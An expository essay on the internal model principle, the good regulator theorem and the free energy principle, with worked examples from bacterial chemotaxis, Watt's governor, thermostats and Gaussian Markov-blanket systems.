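The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by chemotaxis, moving towards higher concentrations of an attractant. Its receptors control the activity of a kinase, a signalling protein that affects how the cell swims. When the concentration changes, the kinase's activity changes too. If the concentration then stays constant, the activity returns to its resting level and the cell goes back to moving at random. This return is called adaptation, and it leaves the cell able to detect the next change.

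The controller's state here is the amount of methylation on the receptors. Enzymes add or remove methyl groups while kinase activity differs from its resting level, so methylation adds up past errors as z does. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that integral control is built into the structure of a leading model of this network. They also argued that some form of it is necessary for robust perfect adaptation. Earlier experiments had found that the cell adapts precisely even after large changes in its protein levels, the kind of robustness that integral control gives.

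Francis and Wonham's theorem is hard to apply to a cell, though, because it is unclear which part of the cell is the plant and which is the controller. Their form of robustness is also difficult to test in a living thing. Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* (2003) proves a version that requires neither this division nor that form of robustness. It does require signal detection, meaning that the output must react to sudden changes in the input. This rules out a system whose output is always zero, which "adapts" to everything but contains no model of anything. Given signal detection and some technical assumptions, a system that adapts to a class of recurring signals must contain a part that receives only the system's output and can generate every signal in the class.

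"Contain" has a particular meaning in this theorem. The part may appear only after a change of variables, as in a simplified version of a circuit that Bin and colleagues analyse. An outside concentration c promotes both a response r and an intermediate substance v, and v holds the response down:

dv/dt = c − v, dr/dt = c/v − r

At any constant input c, v settles at c and r settles at 1, so the circuit adapts perfectly. It has no apparent feedback, since r affects only its own decay. But if we define z = r − ln v, the equations give dz/dt = 1 − r, so z integrates the error. It also records the input, since it settles at 1 − ln c. The integrator exists mathematically, but no molecule in the circuit corresponds to z, and one would find z only by looking for the right combination of quantities.

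Applying the theorem to real cells also calls for caution, for two reasons. First, according to *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation*, perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in cells, and near-perfect adaptation, which the theorem doesn't cover, may serve them just as well. Second, the mechanism may have a purpose other than keeping the kinase activity constant. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* analyses the same integral feedback as a way of measuring how fast the concentration changes, with adaptation as a consequence.

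### The general version and its four assumptions

In the 1980s Hepburn and Wonham extended the principle beyond linear systems. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs Hepburn and Wonham's result in discrete time, using only sets of states and rules for updating them. In this version, a system M models a system X if some function f maps the states of X onto all the states of M, and updating X and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then updating M.

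They find four assumptions in Hepburn and Wonham's work:

1. The whole system consists of an environment that runs on its own, a plant that the environment and the controller both affect, and a controller that receives input only from the plant.
2. From any starting point, the whole system eventually enters a set of target states and stays there for good.
3. Once it is there, the controller runs autonomously, so that its next state depends only on its present one.
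4. Once it is there, each state of the environment occurs together with exactly one state of the whole system.

Integral control illustrates all of these, except that its error reaches zero only in the limit. The environment is d, which never changes. The error approaches zero from any starting point. When the error is zero, z stops responding to the plant, and if d = 3, then x must be 0 and z must be 1.5.

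From assumptions 1 to 3, Baltieri and colleagues derive that the controller models the whole regulated system, including the plant, the environment and the controller itself. The function f reads off the controller's part of the overall state, and autonomy ensures that updating the whole system and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then updating the controller. The result is modest, because the three assumptions hold even when the plant stays on target without help and the controller is only a clock running beside it. The clock then models the whole system but gives us information only about itself. Baltieri and colleagues class such a case, in which the parts don't interact, as a trivial model.

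Assumption 4 turns this into a model of the environment. If the environment's state determines the state of everything else, it determines the controller's state too. There is then a function from environment states to controller states, and the controller models the environment in the sense defined above. The assumption rules out the idle clock, since the same environment state can occur with any position of its hands.

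Baltieri and colleagues call this assumption strong and hard to motivate in practice, and they don't think a model has to satisfy it. They say little about why it is hard to motivate, but a small change to the integral controller shows the difficulty. If the controller has two integrators that both add up the error, and it pushes with u = −z₁ − z₂, the error still goes to zero and z₁ + z₂ still ends up at 3. But the difference between z₁ and z₂ never changes, so a controller that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1.5, 1.5), and one that starts at (1, 0) ends at (2, 1). The environment's state no longer determines the controller's, so assumption 4 fails, even though this controller regulates perfectly and d is as easy to read from it as before. Any controller that keeps some memory of its own past will have the same problem.

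An engineer could reply that the eventual behavior of a well-designed loop should not depend on how the loop started. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, a short note that also uses only sets and functions, includes much the same condition in what he calls internal stability. The states in which the whole system ends up must form a copy of the environment. This is a sensible specification for a machine, but it is harder to see why an organism should meet it, because organisms keep many traces of their history that have nothing to do with their present surroundings.

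Noise is a more practical problem for Assumption 3. Suppose random jolts keep moving x, making exactly zero error impossible, and the target is to keep x between −0.5 and 0.5. The controller has to respond to jolts before they push x out of that range, so its next state depends on the plant even while x is within it. Baltieri and colleagues acknowledge that many control strategies violate the assumption for reasons like this. A bacterium, whose molecules are in constant random motion, could satisfy it only approximately.

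### A belief that ignores the evidence

Even where all the assumptions hold, the model can be very coarse. For example, an environment might cycle through four phases, A, B, C and D, in a fixed order, and push the plant only in B and D. A controller that alternates between "rest" and "push" can keep this plant on target. It models the environment by the definition above, with A and C corresponding to "rest" and B and D to "push", but it doesn't distinguish A from C.

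Wonham's note avoids this by also requiring detectability, which means that anyone who watched the controller for long enough could work out the environment's state. The controller's copy of the environment is then exact. The explanatory essay *The Internal Model Principle* argues that one can meet this condition by relabelling the environment's states, counting two as different only if they eventually make a difference to the controller. A and C would then be one phase and B and D another, and the alternating controller would be a perfect model of a two-phase world because of how we had described the environment.

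Baltieri and colleagues then ask whether a model of this kind relates to Bayesian belief. The relevant form of Bayesian reasoning is filtering, in which a reasoner updates its belief about a hidden state that changes over time. They interpret each controller state as the belief that the environment is in one of the corresponding states. "Rest" means "A or C", and "push" means "B or D". These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities. As the controller alternates between rest and push, the belief alternates between "A or C" and "B or D", and it is always true.

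Their theorem is that every model of an autonomous system, in the control-theoretic sense, yields a consistent Bayesian filter in this way. The internal model principle can therefore be read in terms of beliefs, through what the report calls an interpretation map. But the filter is degenerate, because observations never change the belief. An observer who knew the real cycle and saw phase A would conclude that B comes next. The filter in the theorem uses a blurred version of the cycle, in which A and C both lead to "B or D", so even learning the exact phase would not change its belief about the next one. No environment state belongs to more than one of the filter's beliefs.

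The integral controller's belief is a single value with no uncertainty. At z = 1.5, the belief is that d is 3. The controller looks much more like it is learning from evidence while the error drives z from 0 towards 1.5, but the theorem doesn't cover this period because it applies only once regulation has succeeded. Baltieri and colleagues also emphasise that the model is a map between two systems, which a designer or theorist describes from outside. It need not correspond to a mechanism inside the controller.

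### The Kalman filter, and when estimation separates from control

A Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman introduced in 1960, is a system whose state really does change with each observation as Bayes' rule requires. It applies to linear systems with Gaussian noise, where the posterior is always a Gaussian distribution and a mean and a variance describe it completely. At each step the filter predicts the hidden quantity, takes a reading, and corrects the prediction:

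new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

The gain K is P/(P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the error in the reading. Suppose the hidden quantity drifts at random, with variance 1 per step, and R is 2. In the long run P settles at 2, so K is 0.5. If the prediction is 3 and the reading is 5, the new estimate is 4. This estimate is the posterior mean, and the posterior variance is 1. The next step of drift raises the variance back to 2.

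The filter keeps depending on its readings only because the drift continues. If the drift stopped, the gain would fall to 1/3, then 1/4, then 1/5 and so on towards zero, and the filter would give less and less weight to its observations. The internal model principle describes the end point of this process, since nothing unpredictable remains once the controller is in step with its exosystem.

Some evidence suggests that people combine prediction and correction in this way. Bin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people moved one arm in the dark, sometimes with a force helping or resisting, and then reported where it was. A Kalman filter that combined sensation with predictions of the effects of the person's own commands described the errors well, but a system that relied on sensation alone did not. The filter's model would be of the plant (the arm), so the internal model principle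 doesn't predict it. The reviewers still consider it an open question whether the nervous system represents such models explicitly or only computes them implicitly.

A filter only estimates the state, but a regulator also has to act. The two tasks can be solved separately if the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the cost to be minimised is quadratic, for example the average squared error. The best controller then computes the posterior mean and acts as if that mean were the true state. The designer can work out the filter without knowing the cost, and the rule for acting without knowing how noisy the readings are.

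Suppose the controller in the drift example can add any amount to the hidden quantity after each reading, and its goal is to keep that quantity near zero. The best action is to subtract the current estimate. The average squared error is then 2, compared with 3 for a controller that subtracts the raw reading and 1 for one whose readings are exact.

The separation fails when acting affects what the controller can learn. Suppose a push is equally likely to move the quantity in the intended direction or the opposite one, and that the direction never changes. On average, a push has no effect, so a controller that acted on this average would never push if pushing carried any penalty. A better controller would push once to find out which way the quantity moves. The best action still depends only on the posterior, but on the whole distribution rather than just its mean, and the controller now acts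 partly to improve its estimate.

Even when the separation holds, the controller need not store its estimate. In the drift example, the controller has always just subtracted its latest estimate, so its prediction for the next step is always zero and its next estimate is half the next reading. The best controller therefore multiplies each reading by −0.5 and stores nothing. Its action is always minus the posterior mean, yet it has no internal state that could hold a belief. If its actions were penalized, it would subtract only part of each estimate and would have to store the rest.

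## Does a regulator with no visible model still have beliefs about its environment?

The controller at the end of the previous section multiplies each reading by −0.5 and stores nothing, yet no other controller would do better. Some researchers in cognitive science have used devices like this to argue that successful behaviour needs no internal model. A 2025 theorem shows that an observer can assign beliefs about the environment to any device that regulates successfully, even one with no visible model, although some of these beliefs are uninteresting.

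### Three devices without a model

James Watt's centrifugal governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, the arms rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder offered the governor as an example of how cognition might work without representations. A computer doing the same job would measure the engine's speed, compare it with a target and calculate a valve setting. The governor has no such steps, because the arms and the engine affect each other continuously.

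The governor does not even meet the conditions of the internal model principle. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg, 2020) sets out the standard equations, in which the steam provides a torque of k cos θ, where θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical. The engine settles when this torque equals the load G. Its settled speed is proportional to 1/√G, so the governor, like a proportional controller, always leaves some error. A load that is 10% heavier slows the engine by about 5%.

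Van Gelder argued that calling the arm angle a representation of the engine's speed explains nothing, and that standard accounts of the governor never call it one. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replies that these accounts rely on a representation without using the word. The valve responds only to the arms, so we can understand why it closes at the right moment only if we see that the angle stands in for the speed. For Bechtel, something is a representation ultimately because of its function for a user, which here is the valve. The angle is a very modest representation, since it covers only the engine's current speed and predicts nothing.

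The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary vehicles in a 1984 book. *Planet Braitenberg* (Smart, 2020) describes them as thought experiments that combine simple control systems with well-placed sensors and motors. One vehicle has a light sensor and a driven wheel on each side, and each sensor slows the wheel on its own side. If there is a lamp to the left, the left wheel turns more slowly and the vehicle swings left, towards the lamp. It slows down as the light gets brighter and finally stops, facing the lamp. Braitenberg joked that this vehicle loves the light, but it has only two connections and no memory. He drew a lesson he called the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". The web page *Braitenberg Vehicles* explains this to mean that guessing a mechanism from behaviour is much harder than building one that produces the behaviour.

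Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* describes a more demanding case. A simulated agent moves left and right as objects fall towards it, and it has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Seven distance sensors feed a network of 14 artificial neurons, including the sensory neurons. An evolutionary algorithm set the connection strengths, selecting only for performance. The best agent averaged 97% of the maximum score over 10,000 random trials.

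This agent first centres itself under the falling object and then scans back and forth. The scans get smaller until the agent is directly below a circle, but if the object is a diamond, the agent makes a large movement away. Beer attributes the discrimination to the interaction of network, body and object. On his view, the network's states matter because of how they affect its response to later inputs, and any content we assign to them matters much less. Even the agent's mistakes depend on the geometry of the scene. It always catches a diamond that starts exactly overhead, because the scene is then symmetrical and nothing can start a movement to either side.

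### The theorem

Conant and Ashby looked inside the regulator for a copy of the system it regulates. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and Capucci look instead for a consistent way to assign beliefs to the regulator's states.

They represent the agent and its environment as two machines that affect each other in discrete time steps. Let μ be the agent's state and η the environment's state. Each step has three parts:

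1. The agent's state determines its action, a = r(μ).
2. The environment moves to a new state and produces a sensor value, (η′, s) = e(η, a).
3. The agent moves to a new state, μ′ = u(μ, s).

Nothing is random, so the pair (μ, η) determines everything that happens afterwards.

The good set G contains the pairs (μ, η) that count as success. It can restrict only the environment, for example when a thermostat has to keep a room warm, or only the agent, for example when an animal has to keep its own body warm. In both cases, the beliefs in the theorem are about the environment.

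A regulating set R is a non-empty set of pairs inside G that the system never leaves once it is in R. The agent is a good regulator if at least one such set exists. This definition is lenient because nothing has to bring the system into R, or back to R after a disturbance. A motionless hand would count as a good regulator of a broomstick that starts perfectly upright on it. Hepburn and Wonham's version of the internal model principle, by contrast, requires the system to reach its target from any starting point.

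The interpretation map assigns to each agent state the environment states that occur with it in R:

ψ(μ) = {η : (μ, η) is in R}

An observer reads ψ(μ), a set of environmental states, as the belief that the environment is in one of them. The belief assigns no probabilities to these states, as in the work of Baltieri and colleagues on the internal model principle.

For these to be beliefs in any useful sense, they must change as a careful reasoner's would. Suppose someone knows that the environment's state is in a set B, takes action a and receives the sensor value s. She can conclude that the new state is in

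update(B, a, s) = {η′ : (η′, s) = e(η, a) for some η in B}

The map ψ is consistent if, for every μ and s,

update(ψ(μ), r(μ), s) ⊆ ψ(u(μ, s))

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The new belief can therefore be less precise than the evidence allows, as if the reasoner had forgotten something, but it can never rule out a state that the evidence leaves open.

A short proof shows that good regulation and consistent belief coincide. Suppose the system never leaves R, and take any η in ψ(μ) that could have produced s. The pair (μ, η) is then in R. After one step the system is at (u(μ, s), η′), which must also be in R, so η′ is in ψ(u(μ, s)). This holds for every such η, so the new belief contains the whole updated set, as consistency requires. The same argument in reverse shows that if the beliefs are consistent, the system never leaves R.

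The other two conditions can also be stated in terms of beliefs. R is non-empty exactly when at least one agent state has a non-empty belief. R lies inside G exactly when each agent state's belief contains only environment states that are good in combination with it. An agent is therefore a good regulator if and only if an observer can consistently interpret it as believing that its goal is met, now and at every later step.

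The theorem does not assume that the agent is optimal, as simple as possible, or able to observe everything, and it uses none of the four assumptions behind the general internal model principle. But the beliefs contain nothing new. Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and Capucci describe the interpretation map as the regulating set "in disguise", and anyone who knows one can write down the other. The theorem therefore shows that successful regulation already has the structure of consistent belief, but it cannot reveal a mechanism inside the agent.

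### A thermostat

Suppose a room's temperature can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the good temperatures are 2 and 3. A thermostat has two states. "On" raises the temperature by one and "off" lowers it by one, but never above 4 or below 1. The sensor measures the new temperature, and the thermostat then switches off at 3 or above and on at 2 or below. With two good starting temperatures and two thermostat states, there are four cases.

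| Thermostat and temperature now | Next temperature | Next thermostat state |
|---|---|---|
| on, 2 | 3 | off |
| off, 3 | 2 | on |
| on, 3 | 4 | off |
| off, 2 | 1 | on |

The first two cases alternate forever, and the last two lead straight to a bad temperature, so the only regulating set is {(on, 2), (off, 3)}. An observer reads "on" as the belief that the temperature is 2, and "off" as the belief that it is 3. These beliefs update correctly, since someone who knows that the temperature is 2 and turns on the heating should expect 3.

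The beliefs can also be false. Suppose sunshine raises the room's temperature from 2 to 4 while the heating is on. The thermostat switches off, and the observer still interprets "off" as the belief that the temperature is 3. This does not violate the consistency condition. A reasoner who was certain of 2 had ruled out a reading of 4, and the condition does not restrict what she believes after a reading she considered impossible. To account for the weather properly, the observer would have to include it in the environment's state.

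While the system stays in this regulating set, the sensor gives the thermostat no new information, because each reading is the only one that the current belief allows. A timer that alternated between on and off would support the same beliefs if it started in step with the room. The filter in the previous section had the same weakness, since observations never changed its belief.

### Doorstops and detectives

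A doorstop keeps a door open by staying in place. It has one state, and the theorem assigns that state one belief, which is the whole regulating set. If the door stays within some range of positions, the doorstop's "belief" is that the door is in that range, and this belief never changes. The update is always consistent, because a door in the range now will still be in the range at the next step.

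The theorem covers the doorstop, but Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and Capucci do not recommend taking the interpretation seriously. They call it trivial because the belief does not depend in any interesting way on the agent's state, however complicated the environment is. At the other extreme, they describe a detective who looks for clues, questions witnesses and rules out suspects. Her state would correspond to different beliefs at different times, depending on what she had found out. They call her "intertwined" with her environment because what she learns affects what she does, which affects what she learns next.

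The 2025 theorem accounts for the apparent counterexamples because every good regulator has a model in this sense, though some of the models are trivial. Conant and Ashby concluded that designers of regulators should begin by building a model. The theorem doesn't support this advice, because even a doorstop counts as having a model, so a designer can satisfy the theorem without building a model first.

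The three devices at the start of this section do better than the doorstop. Suppose the governor's environment consists of the engine's speed and a constant load, and the regulating set contains the settled states for a range of loads. Each arm angle then occurs with exactly one speed and one load. An angle of 60°, whose cosine is 0.5, means that the load is half the torque that the fully open valve would provide. An observer can therefore read the angle as an exact belief about the load, which no part of the governor measures directly. (The theorem itself works in discrete steps, so this example carries its definitions over to continuous time.)

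Similarly, the sensor signals in Braitenberg's vehicle vary with the position of the lamp, and the patterns of activity in Beer's network vary with the objects and their positions. These beliefs change with the evidence, so they are not trivial, but the theorem provides no scale for comparing them with the detective's. The idle clock of the previous section, which Baltieri and colleagues class as a trivial model, is one extreme. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* leaves open how to measure degrees of intertwining beyond it.

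### The consistency equation

The idea of checking whether assigned beliefs are consistent comes from *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021), which uses probabilities instead of sets. The paper starts with a machine whose state μ changes when it receives an input s. An interpretation of the machine includes a model, which gives the probability p(s | h) of each input under each hypothesis h about something hidden. It also includes an interpretation map, which assigns a belief q_μ(h) to each state.

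If the hidden quantity never changes, the interpretation is consistent when

q_μ(h) p(s | h) = p_μ(s) q_μ′(h)

for every hypothesis and every case in which the input s can take the machine from μ to μ′. Here p_μ(s) is the probability of s according to the belief q_μ. The equation is Bayes' rule, with the belief assigned to the machine's next state in place of the posterior. A longer version covers hidden quantities that change over time.

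One of their examples is a counter that adds 1 when the input is +1 and subtracts 1 when the input is −1. They interpret it as inferring which of two coins produces the inputs, where the first coin gives +1 three quarters of the time and the second gives +1 a quarter of the time. If the two coins are equally likely when the count is 0, the probability of the first coin is 0.75 at a count of 1 and 0.9 at a count of 2. These beliefs are consistent with Bayes' rule. At a count of 1, the probability that the next input is +1 is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, and after that input the probability of the first coin is 0.5625/0.625 = 0.9.

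But the two coins could equally well give +1 with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The beliefs at counts of 1 and 2 would then be 0.9 and 0.988, which are just as consistent. Nothing in the counter favours either interpretation. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and also that consistent beliefs may be wrong, since the inputs might not come from a coin at all. Whether a given interpretation is consistent is still a factual question, because that depends on how the machine's state changes.

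The equation also excludes many systems. Virgo and colleagues prove that if a finite machine can go from any state to any other whatever the input, it has only trivial interpretations, which assign the same belief to every state. This is because a single input could lead to any state, and the equation requires all the possible resulting states to have the same posterior.

The enzyme from the first section is a machine of this kind. It can become active or inactive whether or not the receptor holds sugar, so its state at any moment supports only a trivial interpretation. The interpretation in the first section worked because it assigned beliefs to the enzyme's average activity. The 2025 theorem assumes that nothing is random, and Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and Capucci say that extending it to random systems is not straightforward.

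### What the observer has to choose

To apply the 2025 theorem, an observer must first choose where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent's goal is, and which regulating set describes how it achieves that goal.

The governor illustrates the first choice. We normally treat it as the agent and the engine as its environment, but Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg point out that we could equally treat the engine as an agent that controls what it "observes" of the governor. The goal isn't a physical property of the system either. For a robot, it may come from the designer's specification, and for an organism, it may be a biologist's hypothesis about what evolution selected for.

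The effect of the third choice is easiest to see if we relax the thermostat's goal so that all four temperatures count as good. Several regulating sets are then available, three of which are listed below.

| Regulating set | Belief when on | Belief when off |
|---|---|---|
| (on, 2), (off, 3) | 2 | 3 |
| (on, 1), (on, 2), (off, 3), (off, 4) | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| All eight pairs | 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 1, 2, 3 or 4 |

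The sensor matters in the second row. Someone who believes the temperature is 1 or 2 and turns on the heating should expect a reading of 2 or 3. A reading of 3 switches the thermostat off, and the belief becomes "3 or 4". This belief is vaguer than the reading justifies, but the consistency condition allows it. The timer does not fit these beliefs, because it would switch off after raising the temperature from 1 to 2.

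In the last row, the beliefs are the same in both states, so the interpretation is as uninformative as the doorstop's. The thermostat and the goal are the same in all three rows, so whether the thermostat's model is trivial depends partly on the observer. Always choosing the largest regulating set would make the choice unique, but here that set gives the least informative beliefs.

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg give the governor a very different interpretation, using active inference, the part of Friston's theory in which a system acts to bring its observations into line with its predictions. The observation is the arm angle θ. Their assumed model treats it as a noisy reading of a hidden state x, which returns to a set angle θ₀ at a rate α:

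θ = x + noise, dx/dt = −α(x − θ₀) + noise

Under further simplifying assumptions, including a very large α, minimising free energy in this model reproduces the standard equation for the engine near its settled speed.

With a large α, however, the estimate of x hardly responds to the observation. If α is 10 and both kinds of noise have the same variance, arms that are 10° above the set angle raise the estimate by only about 0.1°. The governor then "believes" that the arms are nearly where they should be, and its action makes this true. In the earlier interpretation, the angle expressed an exact belief about the load. Both interpretations fit the same device, and Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg conclude that the model is a description for the observer to use.

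Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and Capucci suggest some ways to reduce the observer's role. One could study every possible boundary, goal and regulating set together, or score them to find the best. One could also argue on biological grounds that some choices are more basic than others, such as a good set containing all the states in which the system still exists. With that good set, the theorem would come very close to the central claim of the free energy principle. Anything that went on existing would be a good regulator, and an observer could read it as having beliefs about its surroundings. This would include the doorstop, though its belief would still be trivial.

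### The connection with the free energy principle

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* grew partly out of an attempt to understand Friston's 2019 monograph without its approximations and technical assumptions. Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and Capucci see a resemblance between their interpretation map and the synchronisation map in some versions of the free energy principle. Their map comes from a set that the system never leaves, much as the synchronisation map comes from a steady state. They say they do not know whether the two results have a precise relationship.

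In 2021 Virgo and colleagues had already compared the two approaches. The belief q_μ(η) that the free energy principle assigns to each internal state has the right form to serve as an interpretation map. But the free energy principle takes its model from the actual steady-state density of the system and its surroundings, whereas an observer of the counter can assume any pair of coins that keeps the beliefs consistent. Using the actual density ties the beliefs to the real environment, but it also requires a steady state, which the consistency equation does not.

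It is unclear whether the beliefs in the free energy principle obey a consistency equation of their own. Such an equation would have to allow for approximate inference and continuous time. Without one, assigning a belief to each internal state does not guarantee that the beliefs change as a reasoner's should when new evidence arrives.

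## How does the free energy principle derive inference from a Markov blanket?

The free energy principle relies on a system's actual steady state, whereas an observer of the counter could choose the coins. The derivation starts with an equation of motion that fits almost anything and ends with internal states that move, on average, as if they were descending free energy.

*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026), one of the latest statements of the derivation, assumes that the motion is noisy, that it has a steady state, and that there is a Markov blanket. A further step, which de Vries writes is "not forced by the dynamics themselves", assigns beliefs to the internal states. A system with one external, one blanket and one internal variable is enough to show what each assumption contributes.

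### A noisy system with a steady state

Let x stand for all the variables of the system and its surroundings, here x = (η, b, μ). The first assumption is that they follow a Langevin equation:

dx/dt = f(x) + noise

The flow f(x) is the average rate of change in state x, and the noise represents fluctuations too fast to follow. In the standard version, the noise is Gaussian, is independent of its past values, and has the same strength Γ (half its variance) in every state. The flow does not change with time.

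For the cell of the first section, let η be the sugar level in the medium, b the activity of the receptors and μ the activity of an enzyme. All three are deviations from their usual levels. Suppose that

dη/dt = −2η + b + noise

db/dt = η − 2b + 0.5μ + noise

dμ/dt = 0.5b − 2μ + noise

with independent noise of strength Γ = 1 in each line. Each variable drifts back towards its usual level, and neighbouring variables pull each other along. The medium and the enzyme affect each other only through the receptors.

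The second assumption is that the system has a steady-state density p(x). If we started many of these cells in different states, their distribution would change at first and then keep a fixed shape, although each cell would keep fluctuating. Friston and colleagues justify this assumption by their definition of a thing. They define it through conditional independence, which is a property of a density, so if the density kept changing, a thing might exist for only an instant. Millidge and colleagues note that the theory takes the steady state as an axiom and does not address how a system reaches it.

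The steady-state density in the example is Gaussian with a mean of zero. Its precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix, determines its shape.

| | η | b | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| b | −1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| μ | 0 | −0.5 | 2 |

The surprisal of a state is therefore

−ln p(η, b, μ) = η² − ηb + b² − 0.5bμ + μ² + constant

### Climbing and circulating

The flow of any such system splits into two parts. If neither Γ nor Q varies from state to state (otherwise there are correction terms), the split is

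f(x) = Γ∇ ln p(x) + Q∇ ln p(x)

Here ∇ ln p(x) is the gradient of the log density, which points in the direction of steepest increase. The first part of the flow moves the system towards more probable states and so reduces surprisal. The second part runs at right angles to the gradient because the matrix Q is antisymmetric, so it carries the system along a contour of equal density. The noise keeps pushing the system away from the peak, which exactly offsets the first part of the flow and keeps the density constant over time.

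In the example Q is zero, so there is only climbing. The slope of the surprisal with respect to μ is 2μ − 0.5b, and the average motion of μ is the same expression with the opposite sign. Now let Q couple η and μ with strength 1. The average motion of b stays the same, but the other two lines become

dη/dt = −2η + 1.5b − 2μ

dμ/dt = 2η − 0.5b − 2μ

This circulating version has the same steady-state density, but one could tell the two apart by running a film of each backwards. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021) explain in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* that the circulation would reverse but the climbing part would look the same.

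A steady state with circulation is called a nonequilibrium steady state, and there is evidence that brains are in something like one. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Kringelbach and colleagues (2025) review brain recordings in *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* and report that activity looks different when played backwards. The difference is larger during cognitive tasks than at rest, and smaller during sleep and under anaesthetics. They caution that in large-scale recordings the difference no longer measures energy consumption.

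Da Costa and colleagues prove that the split exists for every well-behaved system of this type with a smooth, positive steady-state density. Climbing the log density therefore requires neither a blanket nor inference. A speck of dust jittering in a bowl does it too, because it spends most of its time near the bottom and tends to drift back there. Any connection to inference has to come from the remaining steps of the derivation.

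### The blanket and the synchronisation map

The third assumption is that η and μ are independent given b in the steady-state density. For a Gaussian density, this holds exactly when the precision matrix entry linking η and μ is zero, as it is here. The surprisal then has no term containing both variables, so for a given b, the surprisal is the sum of one part that depends on η and another that depends on μ.

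The part that contains η is η² − ηb, so given b, η has mean b/2 and variance 0.5. Likewise, given b, μ has mean b/4 and variance 0.5. The overall correlation between η and μ is only about 0.15, and it arises entirely through their shared dependence on b.

Since the average external state is b/2 and the average internal state is b/4, the first is always twice the second. Multiplication by two is the synchronisation map. Da Costa and colleagues use it to assign a belief to each internal state:

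q_μ(η) = a Gaussian with mean 2μ and variance 0.5

When b is 2, the average internal state is 0.5. This encodes a belief about η with mean 1 and variance 0.5, which is exactly the posterior p(η | b = 2). The internal state determines only the mean. The variance is the same for every μ, and Da Costa and colleagues take it from the true posterior rather than from anything inside the cell.

No such map exists if b and μ are uncoupled. If we replace the entry −0.5 with zero, the average of μ is zero whatever b is, while the average of η is still b/2. A function would have to take the same internal average, zero, to 1 when b is 2 and to −1 when b is −2. (If η were uncoupled from b as well, both averages would always be zero and a trivial map would exist.)

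Da Costa and colleagues give a general condition for Gaussian systems. A synchronisation map exists if and only if any two blanket states that produce the same average internal state also produce the same average external state. In terms of the precision matrix Π, the condition is

ker Π_μb ⊆ ker Π_ηb

where the kernel, ker, contains the changes in b that have no effect on the average in question. The inside can therefore lose information about the blanket, provided that the lost information had no bearing on the average outside. Their illustration is the eye, where many patterns of light on the retina lead to the same signal in the visual cortex. That does no harm if all these patterns come from the same scene.

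The condition holds with probability one if the couplings between μ and b are random and there are at least as many internal variables as blanket variables. To illustrate the map, Da Costa and colleagues drew a million samples from a Gaussian distribution with a Markov blanket, sorted them by blanket state, and averaged the internal and external states in each group. The internal averages predicted the external ones only when the condition held.

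But the condition can hold even when the coupling is weak. If the entry linking b and μ were −0.01, the average of μ would be 0.005b. The map would then be multiplication by 100, and it would still take the average internal state exactly to the average external state. At b = 2, the average of μ would be 0.01, but μ itself would typically differ from that average by about 0.7.

### The average internal state and the actual one

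The actual μ usually differs from its average, and the blanket condition means that, given b, it contains no further information about η. At b = 2, η has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5 whether μ is 0, 0.5 or 3.

The map also gives a poor estimate of η to someone who can see only μ. If μ is 0.5 and b is unknown, the correct belief about η has a mean of about 0.08 and a variance of 0.67. The map gives a mean of 1, because applying it means treating 0.5 as the average μ for some blanket state, when it could easily be a chance fluctuation around zero.

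The divergence between the belief that the map assigns to the actual internal state and the exact posterior is (2μ − b/2)², which has an average of 2 given b. If we ignored the cell and always used the overall distribution of η as our belief, the average divergence would be about 0.21. So in this example, a belief that never changed would be far more accurate than one read from the enzyme's momentary state. With the weaker coupling of −0.01, the average divergence from reading the enzyme would rise to 5,000.

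As with the enzyme in the first section, the exact result therefore describes averages over many occasions with the same b, or over many similar cells.

### From climbing to descending free energy

The last step connects these beliefs with motion. Da Costa and colleagues define free energy as

F(b, μ) = KL[q_μ(η) || p(η | b)] − ln p(b, μ)

The surprisal here is that of the blanket and internal states together. The variable μ therefore appears in F in two roles, in the first term as the label of a belief and in the second as a physical quantity with its own probability. The values for b = 2 are as follows. (The surprisals are logarithms of densities, so only the differences between rows matter.)

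| μ | Mean of the belief about η | Divergence from the posterior | Surprisal of (b, μ) | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.332 | 5.332 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.145 | 4.395 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 4.082 | 4.082 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4.332 | 5.332 |

While b stays at 2, the average motion of μ is 1 − 2μ, so μ tends toward 0.5 from either side. This average motion equals minus the slope, with respect to μ, of the surprisal of (b, μ). The external state η does not appear because the blanket condition leaves no term that contains both η and μ. Millidge and colleagues call the general form of this step the marginal flow lemma, which expresses the motion of each group of variables in terms of a density that leaves out the variables beyond the blanket.

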